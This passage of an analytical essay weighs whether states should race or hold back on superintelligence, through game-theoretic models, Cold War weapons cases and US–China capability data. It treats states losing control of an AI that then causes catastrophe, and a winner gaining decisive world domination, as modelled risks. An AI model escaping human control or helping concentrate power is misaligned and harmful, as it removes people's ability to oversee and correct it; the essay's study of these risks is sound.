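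The other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower receives half of V, nobody gains by being first. A somewhat smaller share, q|D|/(I + 2q|D|), is enough to close the suicide region. In the example, that share is 40% when catastrophe is worth −10 and almost 49% when it is worth −100. Tan suggests a windfall clause, a treaty that would oblige the winner to redistribute its gains.

Prize sharing also reduces what a state loses by holding back in Papenhausen's model, because it raises L, the payoff of losing, towards W, the payoff of winning. But the winner has to keep its promise after it has won, and if AGI gives it a decisive advantage, the loser has no way to collect its share. A windfall clause is most credible when the winner's lead is modest, which is also when losing does less harm.

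Tan doubts the common hope that a limited AI disaster would frighten governments into cooperating, much as the Chernobyl accident changed attitudes to nuclear power. Such a disaster would convince governments that a full catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but the severity of a catastrophe doesn't affect the point at which they prefer to deploy first. He thinks a limited disaster would help only if governments responded by introducing liability or prize sharing.

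The shared danger could even speed up the race if each state trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. The catastrophe terms then no longer cancel, and the advantage of leading grows by |D| times the difference between the two risks. Suppose a state puts its own chance of losing control at 20% and its rival's at 30%, with D at −10 and the cost of building at 1. The extra advantage is 10 × 0.1 = 1, which offsets the whole cost of building. The state would deploy an AGI of no value to it, just to keep its rival from going first. Tan calls this extra advantage the saviour premium, and he finds the reasoning behind it in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Both rivals may believe they are the safer one, but at most one can be right. A state that thought its rival more careful than itself would have a reason to let the rival lead.

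Tan is probably too pessimistic about warning shots. Governments would learn something about q as well as D from a disaster, and q does affect the decision. In the first example, raising q from 20% to 50% moves the lower threshold from 1.25 to 2. A larger D also makes agreements easier to reach. In Papenhausen's model, with W at 1, L at −1 and q at 20%, a warning shot that moved a state's estimate of catastrophe from −10 to −20 would lower the required confidence from 40% to 20%.

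### When a second racer adds to the danger

In Papenhausen's model, restraint lowers a state's expected payoff by (1 − q)(W − L)/2. This amount doesn't depend on D, the value of a catastrophe, and neither does Tan's lower threshold. If W is 1, L is −1 and q is 10%, restraint lowers the payoff by 0.9 whether D is −10 or −10,000.

That holds only if q is the same whether one state races or both do. Let q₁ be the chance of catastrophe when only the rival races, and q₂ the chance when both do. If losing is as bad as winning is good, the cost of restraint becomes

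P − S = (1 − q₁)|L| − (q₂ − q₁)|D|

The first term is what a state gives up by letting its rival win. The second is the harm it would do to itself and others by making the race more dangerous. Suppose catastrophe is again worth −10 and a second racer raises its probability from 10% to 20%. Racing now gives −2 and holding back still gives −1.9, so holding back is better by 0.1 even though the rival is certain to race. The two choices would be equal if a second racer raised the probability to 19% instead.

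The table shows, for other payoffs, the break-even chance of catastrophe in a two-sided race. Above that chance, a state should hold back. The calculation assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe when the rival races alone and sets the value of winning at 1. The inputs are invented for illustration, and the calculation doesn't come from any of the papers.

| Life under a dominant rival (L) | Catastrophe worth −10 | Catastrophe worth −100 |
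|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 15% | 10.5% |
| −1 | 19% | 10.9% |
| −5 | 44% | 12.8% |

Spillover makes the sucker's payoff worse in every cell, but it reduces what a state loses by holding back only if holding back lowers the total risk. How much it has to lower the risk depends on D, the size of the catastrophe. If a second racer adds any risk at all, a large enough catastrophe makes holding back the better choice, though its size is irrelevant if the second racer adds none. For example, suppose a state considers defeat as bad as victory is good, and extinction a hundred times as bad as defeat. It should hold back if joining the race adds just one percentage point to the risk of extinction.

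People who argue that a state should race because its rival will build superintelligence anyway must therefore also assume either that a second racer makes almost no difference to the risk or that life under the rival would be nearly as bad as extinction.

### Haste, and harm from the loser's AI

One reason a second racer might add risk is that competition encourages haste. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this. Several teams are trying to build the first AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses how many precautions to take, from none to complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The more precautions the winner skips, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

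The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. Armstrong and his co-authors call this enmity and measure it from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, the risk of disaster is

1 − μ/(en)

where n is the number of teams, e is enmity, and μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. (The risk is zero if μ is larger than en.) With μ at 1 and maximum enmity, two teams produce a 50% chance of disaster and five teams 80%. Halving the enmity brings the risk down to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

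If taking every precaution guaranteed safety, a team with no competitors would face no risk, because it would gain nothing by skipping any of them. A second racer would then create all the danger. This surely exaggerates the effect of competition. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a lone racer could go slowly and still fail. A rival country may also contain several companies racing one another, and these would keep cutting corners after a foreign competitor dropped out.

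Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous when all the teams know one another's capabilities. In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team with a close competitor has the most reason to take chances. An agreement that relied on inspection could therefore increase the danger. But Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) showed in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that this result depends partly on the assumption that the best score always wins. When they allowed for luck in a race between two states, public knowledge of capabilities was less risky than each state knowing only its own, except in races where a small lead was very likely to bring victory. States that learn their capabilities are far apart tend to compete less.

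The other reason is that the loser's AI might also cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI can do so. Papenhausen assumes the same in a footnote to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, reasoning that the first superintelligence could defeat any later one or prevent its creation. If that is wrong, a race between two states creates two chances of catastrophe. If each racer has a 10% chance of losing control, the two failures are independent, and either would ruin everyone, the combined risk is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, the same as the break-even in the table. With the table's payoffs, any chance above 10% per racer would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.

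Papenhausen wrote in reply to a reader that if a loser's misaligned AI can also cause doom, mutual restraint can become the only stable outcome whenever q, each racer's chance of losing control, is above some threshold. That threshold depends on how dangerous the loser's AI is. In the example, suppose an uncontrolled AI that arrives second has only a 50% chance of causing catastrophe, perhaps because the winner's system often contains it. Then q must exceed 20%, rather than 10%, before restraint is the best response to a rival who is certain to race. If the second AI's chance of causing catastrophe is 10% or less, restraint is not the best response at any q below 100%.

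Treating each country's risk of disaster as independent may overstate the case for restraint. Two countries that train similar systems by similar methods could easily fail for the same reason. Both will succeed if superintelligence is easy to control, and both will fail if controlling it is beyond current science, so a second attempt adds little risk in either case. It adds the most risk when failure comes from accident and carelessness, like a missed test or a stolen model.

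Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the outcome and found that the more those precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes. Safety is then a public good. Each state's precautions slow it down, but part of the benefit depends on what the other does, so both take fewer of them. The loser is also likely to be the more reckless of the two. In the version of the Armstrong model where each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take fewer precautions.

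On the other hand, a laggard might leave its unsafe AI switched off. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a strategic model published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. It predicts that if the two states are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

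The fear of losing the race partly conflicts with the fear that the loser's AI would cause a disaster. Losing is worst if the first superintelligence lets its owner impose its will on everyone. But that owner could also shut down the loser's project before it did any harm, so a second racer would add danger only by making the winner hurry. If the first superintelligence doesn't give its owner that much power, the loser's AI remains a threat, but the loser also keeps some power to resist, so losing is less bad. Anyone who argues for racing on the grounds that the winner would control everything and a second racer would add no danger has to explain why the winner wouldn't hurry.

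### How much one side's restraint achieves

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how much risk one competitor can remove by slowing down. Gan models three equal companies rather than states. Each decides what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race runs from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one company destroys the value of all three.

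When all three laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, the race takes 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations rather than estimates. The table compares what happens when one laboratory holds back and the other two adjust with what happens when a common rule binds all three.

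| Restrained laboratory's share for capability research | Rivals' share in response | Risk if one laboratory holds back | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The top row is close to a complete halt and is the best pace for the three companies jointly. If only one of them adopts it, the risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring. Most of this drop comes from that company's own restraint. By Gan's formulas, the risk would still fall to about 61% if the other two ignored it and kept spending 50%.

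So one company's restraint reduces the total risk in this model by much more than the nine percentage points that decided the earlier example. But Gan built much of that result into the model by giving each laboratory a third of the total danger. He says this assumption is meant to isolate the companies' incentives and doesn't estimate how much danger an additional laboratory would create. Someone who thinks the leading project carries nearly all the risk would expect a follower's restraint to reduce it much less.

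Gan finds that when one laboratory slows down slightly, the others slow down too if the prize for winning is large compared with the value that every surviving laboratory keeps, and speed up if it is small. The threshold for this ratio is N(N − 2), where N is the number of laboratories. For the others to slow down, the prize must be worth more than three times what each laboratory keeps if there are three laboratories, and more than fifteen times if there are five. In the main example the ratio is exactly three, the threshold for three laboratories, so slowing down slightly has no effect on the others, though slowing down a lot makes them slow down too.

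When one laboratory slows down, each of the others becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe. But if there are many laboratories, each one's chances also move closer to even, where extra speed helps most. When there are only two competitors, the rival slows down too, however small the prize. If the United States and China behaved like Gan's companies, each could expect a little restraint to produce a little in return. The comparison is loose, because a company that loses this contest stays in business, while a state that loses to a dominant rival might be left with very little.

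Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a conclusion nearly opposite to Tan's. In their model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, and this risk may grow as the gap widens. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, and the firms keep to a safer pace without government enforcement. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are possible.

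The cancellation fails because the rival's speed isn't fixed. Once a firm pulls ahead, it alone determines how far AI outruns safety research. It would suffer from the disaster too, so it has its own reason to stop, and the other firm can pause and rely on that. This can't happen in Tan's game, which ends when somebody deploys. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that nobody ever wins outright, and that a firm that has fallen behind still makes money and can catch up later. They think their results might apply to the United States and China, which is possible if AI advances gradually and in the open. If a few months' lead were enough for permanent dominance, Tan's game would fit better. Secrecy makes restraint harder here too, because the longer a firm can hide its progress before deploying it, the bigger the lead it can build before the other responds.

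A leading country that slows down also leaves its rival with less to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, models two countries, with a follower that starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from knowledge spreading from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower gradually loses most of that source. But some ways of slowing down raise the risk for everyone. In Gan's example, a monthly ceiling on risk makes the leader's own AI safer but increases the global chance of catastrophe when the follower keeps racing. The ceiling has most of its effect late in the race, when AI is already very capable and a pause lets the follower, whose safety research is only half as productive as the leader's, catch up.

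## Historical cases of restraint and of coming second

The modellers in the last two sections assumed how much a state suffers when its rival gets ahead. Weapons programmes offer some evidence. From 1945 to 1949 the Soviet Union faced a rival with the world's only atomic bombs. In 1949 a committee of American scientists advised against rushing to build a hydrogen bomb, even if the Soviets built one. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons, while the Soviet Union kept developing them.

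### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one four years and six weeks later. The physicist Herbert York (1975) recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that most American atomic scientists had predicted a gap of four or five years, but that officials and members of Congress had forgotten the estimate or never heard it. Vannevar Bush, who helped oversee American wartime research, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, however, had expected the Soviets to need around twenty years, according to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, Michael Krepon's history of arms control.

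The United States lost part of its lead as its secrets reached the Soviet Union. Soviet physicists thought a reactor would need enriched uranium until spies reported in 1943 that the Americans and British were managing without it, as Ord (2022) describes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. Klaus Fuchs, a British scientist at Los Alamos, passed on details of the implosion bomb, one of the hardest parts of the project. One of the most important secrets was that a bomb was feasible, and the United States revealed that at Hiroshima. Until then, any government that funded a programme risked spending a fortune and getting nothing. Once Stalin knew the money wouldn't be wasted, he immediately expanded his programme.

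The atomic monopoly brought the United States less than Truman had hoped. He expected a great geopolitical advantage, but Stalin saw the bombing of Japan as a move against the Soviet Union and reacted with hostility, according to the reference essay *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. The Soviets refused to accept the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. In 1948 communists seized power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviets blockaded the land routes to West Berlin, and early the next year Mao's army took Beijing. The United States was far ahead in other ways too at the time. It had come out of the war fairly unscathed, while Britain was close to a financial crisis and the Soviet Union was rebuilding, as Battle (2026) notes in *Atomic Cowboys*.

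Stalin backed down a few times. He dropped a plan to land troops on the Japanese island of Hokkaido in August 1945 after Truman objected, withdrew his army from northern Iran in 1946, and lifted the Berlin blockade in May 1949. Historians still argue about how much the American bomb influenced these decisions. It may also have discouraged an attack on Western Europe, which is why many Americans valued it, but it's hard to know whether Stalin would otherwise have attempted one.

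The United States could have tried to make its dominance permanent by attacking the Soviet Union before the US nuclear monopoly ended. This idea became widespread and influenced war planning, according to the military historian Gian Gentile, but leaders were often cryptic about it because it went against a strong American belief against striking first. An attack also looked unlikely to work, because the US stockpile held only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947 and the Soviet army could have responded by invading Western Europe. NSC-68, a strategy paper that reached Truman in April 1950, judged that most Americans would find such a war unacceptable, and that bombing alone probably wouldn't make the Kremlin surrender or stop it from overrunning most of Eurasia.

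The Soviet Union came second in the race for the atomic bomb and lost fairly little, keeping its independence, its army and its control of Eastern Europe. In the notation of the earlier sections, L, the payoff of living under a dominant rival, was only mildly negative. But the Soviets were racing the whole time, so their experience is better evidence about coming second than about holding back. They were also somewhat lucky. The United States had few bombs and was reluctant to exploit its monopoly, and the Soviet army was within reach of Paris. The American and British programmes began largely out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first, and Hitler would very likely have wanted to use a four-year monopoly.

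If the United States had held back in the early 1940s, perhaps no country would have dominated. The LessWrong essay *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* guesses that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have arrived several years later, and in several countries at about the same time. Winning also did not keep the United States safe for long. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) points out that the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than it had ever been. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even.

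### The hydrogen bomb debate

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, American officials argued in secret about whether to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. It would use an atomic bomb to ignite a fusion reaction in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and designers could keep adding more of it, so the size of the explosion was limited only by what a ship or aircraft could carry.

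The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October, and none of the eight members present supported the idea. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They objected mainly on moral grounds, because a bomb this big could only be used to kill civilians in vast numbers.

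The committee also considered what would happen if the Soviets went ahead alone. Six members argued that an American programme wouldn't deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviets ever used a hydrogen bomb, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a hydrogen bomb of its own. Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wrote a separate opinion proposing that the United States invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought it highly probable that American instruments could detect another country's work once it reached the stage of a test, and they too relied on the atomic stockpile for retaliation if a country cheated.

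The effects of blast support this argument because the area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its energy. The committee estimated that a hydrogen bomb would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an existing atomic bomb but devastate only 20 to 100 times the area. The members weren't sure that a hydrogen bomb would be cheaper per square mile destroyed.

The restraint they asked for was also narrow, since the United States would have given up one weapon while improving most of the others. The same report urged the Commission to study how to produce more fissile material and to step up work on tactical atomic weapons. It also backed tests of the "booster", in which a little fusion fuel makes an atomic bomb more efficient.

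The advocates of the Super included the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, Senator Brien McMahon, and Lewis Strauss, one of the atomic energy commissioners. In York's summary, they saw no moral difference between this weapon and any other, and thought the Soviets were bound to succeed sooner or later. If the United States held back, they believed, it would be choosing at best to become a second-class power, and at worst to surrender. The committee believed that the United States would lose almost nothing by holding back.

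The Atomic Energy Commission told Truman, in a report printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that it could not make the final decision on the hydrogen bomb itself. On 31 January 1950 he ordered work on the bomb to go ahead. By the usual account, his meeting with his advisers lasted seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and concluded that the United States had no choice. But the Commission's advisory committee had already allowed for a Soviet bomb. Its argument was about how much one would matter, which Truman's question did not address.

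Both countries had started high-priority programmes at about the same time, in late 1949 and early 1950. If Truman had taken the committee's advice, he would have held back while his rival raced. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb, code-named Mike, on 1 November 1952. It released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons), about 1,000 times as much as the first atomic bombs. In August 1953 the Soviets tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion and yielded a few hundred kilotons, but they didn't test a true hydrogen bomb until November 1955.

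### York's two alternative histories

York worked out what might have happened if the United States had held back and the Soviets had not. He had been the first director of Livermore, a laboratory that worked on hydrogen bombs, and had since become a supporter of arms control. In both his alternative histories, the United States improves its atomic bombs as the committee recommended, detects the Soviet test of August 1953, and only then begins a crash programme. The two differ in how soon the Soviets get their first true hydrogen bomb.

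| | First American hydrogen bomb | First Soviet hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| **What happened** | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| **Most probable alternative** | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| **Worst plausible alternative** | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

York thought the Soviets would probably have taken longer without the Mike test, because it showed them that a much better design existed and the fallout may have given them clues to that design. The American dates are based on a programme at least as quick as the real one. By 1953 there were better computers, and the booster tests would have given American scientists some experimental results to start from.

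In the worst plausible case, then, the United States would have finished between two months ahead of the Soviets and five months behind them, instead of three years ahead. York didn't think a few months would have mattered. It typically takes years to build a large number of weapons after a successful test, and the United States could produce them faster than the Soviets. In the meantime it would have had very powerful atomic bombs, such as King, a 500-kiloton bomb it tested in the same month as Mike. By the rule implied in the committee's figures, Mike would have destroyed only about seven times as much area as King.

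York concluded that the common belief that restraint would have led to some sort of disaster was "almost surely wrong". Restraint might even have delayed hydrogen bombs until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power. York thought the two leaders might have agreed to limit the bombs, though he put the chance of this at much less than even.

York is convincing about the military balance, but some of his other assumptions are open to question. Soviet weapons scientists have since said that they learned little or nothing from Mike's fallout, which makes York's worst plausible case more likely than he supposed. He also leaves out politics. Allies and voters might have taken a Soviet lead in 1955 as proof of American decline, regardless of how the arsenals compared, and the alarm over Sputnik two years later suggests that many would have. According to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee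 Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, Oppenheimer changed his mind after Teller's work in 1951 showed that the bomb could be built, largely because he thought the Soviets would inevitably build one too.

Restraint seems low-risk in York's account largely because the United States could have changed its mind. Like Jervis's Britain, it could safely have waited to see what happened, since it would have had more than two years between the warning of August 1953 and the first Soviet hydrogen bomb.

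### Biological weapons

The United States held back on biological weapons while its rival, the Soviet Union, raced. In November 1969 President Nixon ended American research on offensive biological weapons and said the country would destroy its stockpiles, as *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts. He signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. The Soviet Union also signed it.

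Nixon didn't think he needed the biological weapons he was giving up. He reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that if anyone used germs against the United States, it would reply with nuclear weapons. Twenty years earlier, the General Advisory Committee had made much the same argument, that the United States could answer hydrogen bombs with atomic bombs.

The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for routine inspections. Soon after signing it, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly developed biological weapons. Defectors and historians have estimated that the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, and defectors said it could make anthrax and smallpox by the ton.

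This work was easy to disguise because defensive and offensive research overlap so much. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* notes that developing a vaccine can involve much the same research as developing a weapon. For example, a Soviet institute had made its anthrax vaccine strains resistant to antibiotics so that doctors could give patients the vaccine and antibiotics together. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* suggests that the Soviets may have used the same knowledge to make antibiotic-resistant weapons.

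The worst known accident happened in the spring of 1979 at a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Somebody removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it. The machinery then ran for several hours, blowing anthrax spores over a ceramics factory and the surrounding area. Soviet reports put the toll at 96 cases and 66 deaths, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Witnesses reported about 105 deaths, and one article reported as many as a thousand. The true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they got a clear picture of the programme only when the head of one of its institutes defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed.

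Restraint did the United States no obvious harm. The Soviets never used biological weapons against it, and they aren't known to have won any concession with them, since it would have been hard to threaten anyone with weapons they denied having. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States worried about unemployed Soviet weapons scientists and leftover germs, but it would have had that problem even if it had kept its own programme. The known victims of the Sverdlovsk anthrax accident were Soviet citizens. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, but an escape of smallpox might have reached countries that had held back.

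Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons turned out well even though the Soviets cheated from the start and the United States couldn't prove it for years. A state doesn't need to trust or inspect its rival if being cheated would do it little harm. But biological weapons are slow and unpredictable, and a nuclear power has little use for them, so a state that gives up a more useful weapon takes a bigger risk.

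### Compton's remark and the burning atmosphere

The Manhattan Project also raised the question of how much risk of universal ruin a country should accept to avoid defeat. In the summer of 1942, Teller realised that an atomic bomb would produce temperatures never before seen on Earth, and wondered whether it could start a fusion reaction in the air or the sea that would spread around the planet. Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the possibility. Compton wrote in his account of their conversation, which Ord quotes, that "the slavery of the Nazis" would be better than such a risk.

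The remark is Compton's later recollection, not a record from 1942. Ord took it from Richard Rhodes's 1986 history of the bomb, and it goes back to Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Compton said almost the same thing to the novelist Pearl Buck, who described their conversation in *The American Weekly* in 1959. By then he knew that the bomb had worked, the atmosphere had survived and the Nazis had lost.

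Compton also sounds less absolute in Buck's article. He says he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the chance came out slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, infers that Compton did say this, because he apparently never corrected it. But the number probably didn't come from a calculation. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, suggested to Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made it up on the spot, and Bethe thought it far too high. In a 1946 article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020, Bethe had explained that the atomic bombs of the day could not make the air, the sea or any other natural substance explode.

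Still, if three in a million was the most Compton would risk, he considered the end of the world about 330,000 times as bad as doing without the bomb. The 10% threshold in Papenhausen's model corresponds to a ratio of only nine. Kent thinks even Compton's limit was much too high. He calculates that the chance of a global catastrophe would have to be no more than about one in a quadrillion a year to match the official standards for radiation hazards.

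Compton never faced the choice he described, because ignition was impossible and Germany had mostly given up on building a bomb by 1942. If both dangers had been real, giving up the American bomb might not have removed either. Ord points out that if Teller had been right, a secret German programme could also have ignited the atmosphere. The Germans had the same worry about a runaway reaction. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg wouldn't promise him that a reaction could be controlled, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of the Earth becoming a glowing star. If Germany had raced on anyway, the United States would have risked both Nazi rule and the burning of the atmosphere by holding back.

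The American physicists had a calculation to rely on. In a 1946 report, Teller and two colleagues found that burning air would always lose energy faster than it produced it, though they admitted that their argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Ord doubts that anyone should have been so confident. In 1954 the same laboratory predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 5 megatons, but it yielded three times that because a form of lithium the scientists had assumed to be inert burned. He argues that with the world at stake, the chance of a major error in the calculation should have been below 1%. Nobody has a comparable calculation for the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, only surveys and personal estimates.

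### How far the comparison goes

In all three weapons cases, the side that held back or came second still had other forces to fight with. The Soviet Union had its army in 1945 and its own atomic bomb four years later. The United States would have had atomic bombs to answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and it had nuclear weapons of every kind to answer Soviet biological weapons. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it brought a very rapid leap in military power and could undermine nuclear deterrence. Unless it can do both, coming second might be as bearable as it was for the Soviet Union in the 1940s. If it can, these cases are a poor guide, because none of them involved a state that had lost its means of retaliation.

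Delay also helped the second side. A bomb has to be tested and then copied many times before it changes the balance of power, and York's conclusion depends on that delay. Software is much quicker to copy, at least for a state that has the computers to run it. American leaders' reluctance to strike first also mattered, because nuclear weapons do nothing until people use them. As AI Frontiers observes, a superintelligence would act on its own, so its owner's caution would protect the rest of the world only while the owner controlled it.

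These three cases also all come from one rivalry, and in two of them the same American nuclear arsenal provided the deterrence, so they shouldn't be counted as separate pieces of evidence that holding back is safe. States without such an arsenal have sometimes done much worse. In 1994, Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of those weapons, so it isn't clear that it could have deterred Russia with them. In the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, China could not counter British steamships and guns, and Britain forced it to open its ports and hand over Hong Kong.

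Races that end in ruin are missing from the record for a different reason. They may leave nobody to write about them. If Kennedy's estimate was right, the nuclear arms race had between a one in three and an even chance of ending in a nuclear war in 1962. A historian who survived such a war would probably not describe the Soviet Union's four years in second place as proof that a state can safely fall behind, because the later war would seem a much more important result of the race.

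## How large a lead would let a rival dominate

People who think losing the AI race would be intolerable believe the loser, unlike the states in the weapons cases, could not fight back. They expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 defined such an advantage as one large enough for complete world domination. Whether China could gain that advantage over a United States that held back depends on how large a lead it would need and what it could do with it.

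### The case that defeat would be intolerable

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner pictures billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than any human, working day and night. He argues that they could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, and that robot factories could mass-produce the new weapons.

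Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, and that a few months might suffice if AI improved fast enough. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops had had plenty of time to dig in. The coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead.

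He also thinks the winner could stay in power for good, which no past dictatorship has done. Robot soldiers and police that obeyed a single leader would never mutiny, and machines could check every citizen for disloyalty.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the company that makes the Claude models, offers a milder version. Anthropic expects advanced AI to speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI becomes a lead in most military technology. It also argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI may remove this limit. As an early example, it cites its Mythos Preview model, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. Firefox's developers used the model to fix more security bugs in a month than they had fixed in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory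 had built such a model first, Anthropic says, Beijing could have used it to attack American infrastructure.

The worst outcome happens only if better models make research much faster, faster research brings a military superiority that nuclear weapons can't offset, and the winner uses that superiority to rule other countries for good. Anthropic doesn't take the argument that far. It says the competition has no finish line. In its good scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and China matches them in 2029 or 2030. In its bad scenario, Chinese models are still a few months behind, but China has put them to use faster. Neither country rules the other in either scenario. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the export controls and access restrictions it recommends, because they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

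### The gap between American and Chinese models

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to late 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The American lead over China has narrowed unevenly. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the American think tank SCSP, gives the lead as roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and 9 in November 2025. A later comparison in the same report puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at 158. American companies have released stronger models since.

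A gap in points converts roughly into months. Epoch AI also found that in 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by 8 points and four months on average. That is two points a month, so a 5-point gap would be about two and a half months. But the lag in months depends on how it is measured, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Suppose American models score 148 in January and 153 in April, and a Chinese model scores 150 in July. The Chinese model is six months behind the weaker American model and three months behind the stronger one. The method scaling01 prefers, drawing a line through the American scores, gives a lag of just under five months.

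Percentages are harder still to interpret. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7% in April 2026. Yet *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), citing Bloomberg Intelligence, puts it at 9% in May and 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, puts it at around 3% by October. These figures can't all belong to one series, and none of them measures military power. More recently, in late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could instead end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chip technology and a crackdown on copying.

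The gap in computing power is much wider. Anthropic cites an analysis which found that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures exaggerate the gap in the computing power companies can use, because Chinese companies also run American chips. Smugglers bring some into China (American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers), and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train models on others in South-East Asian data centres. According to another study Anthropic cites, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions.

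China is stronger in other areas. It installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web, and Aschenbrenner notes that in a decade it built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. On present evidence, though, China is some way from the lead that advocates of racing fear, because it would first have to overtake the United States.

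### Copying, and what would happen if America slowed down

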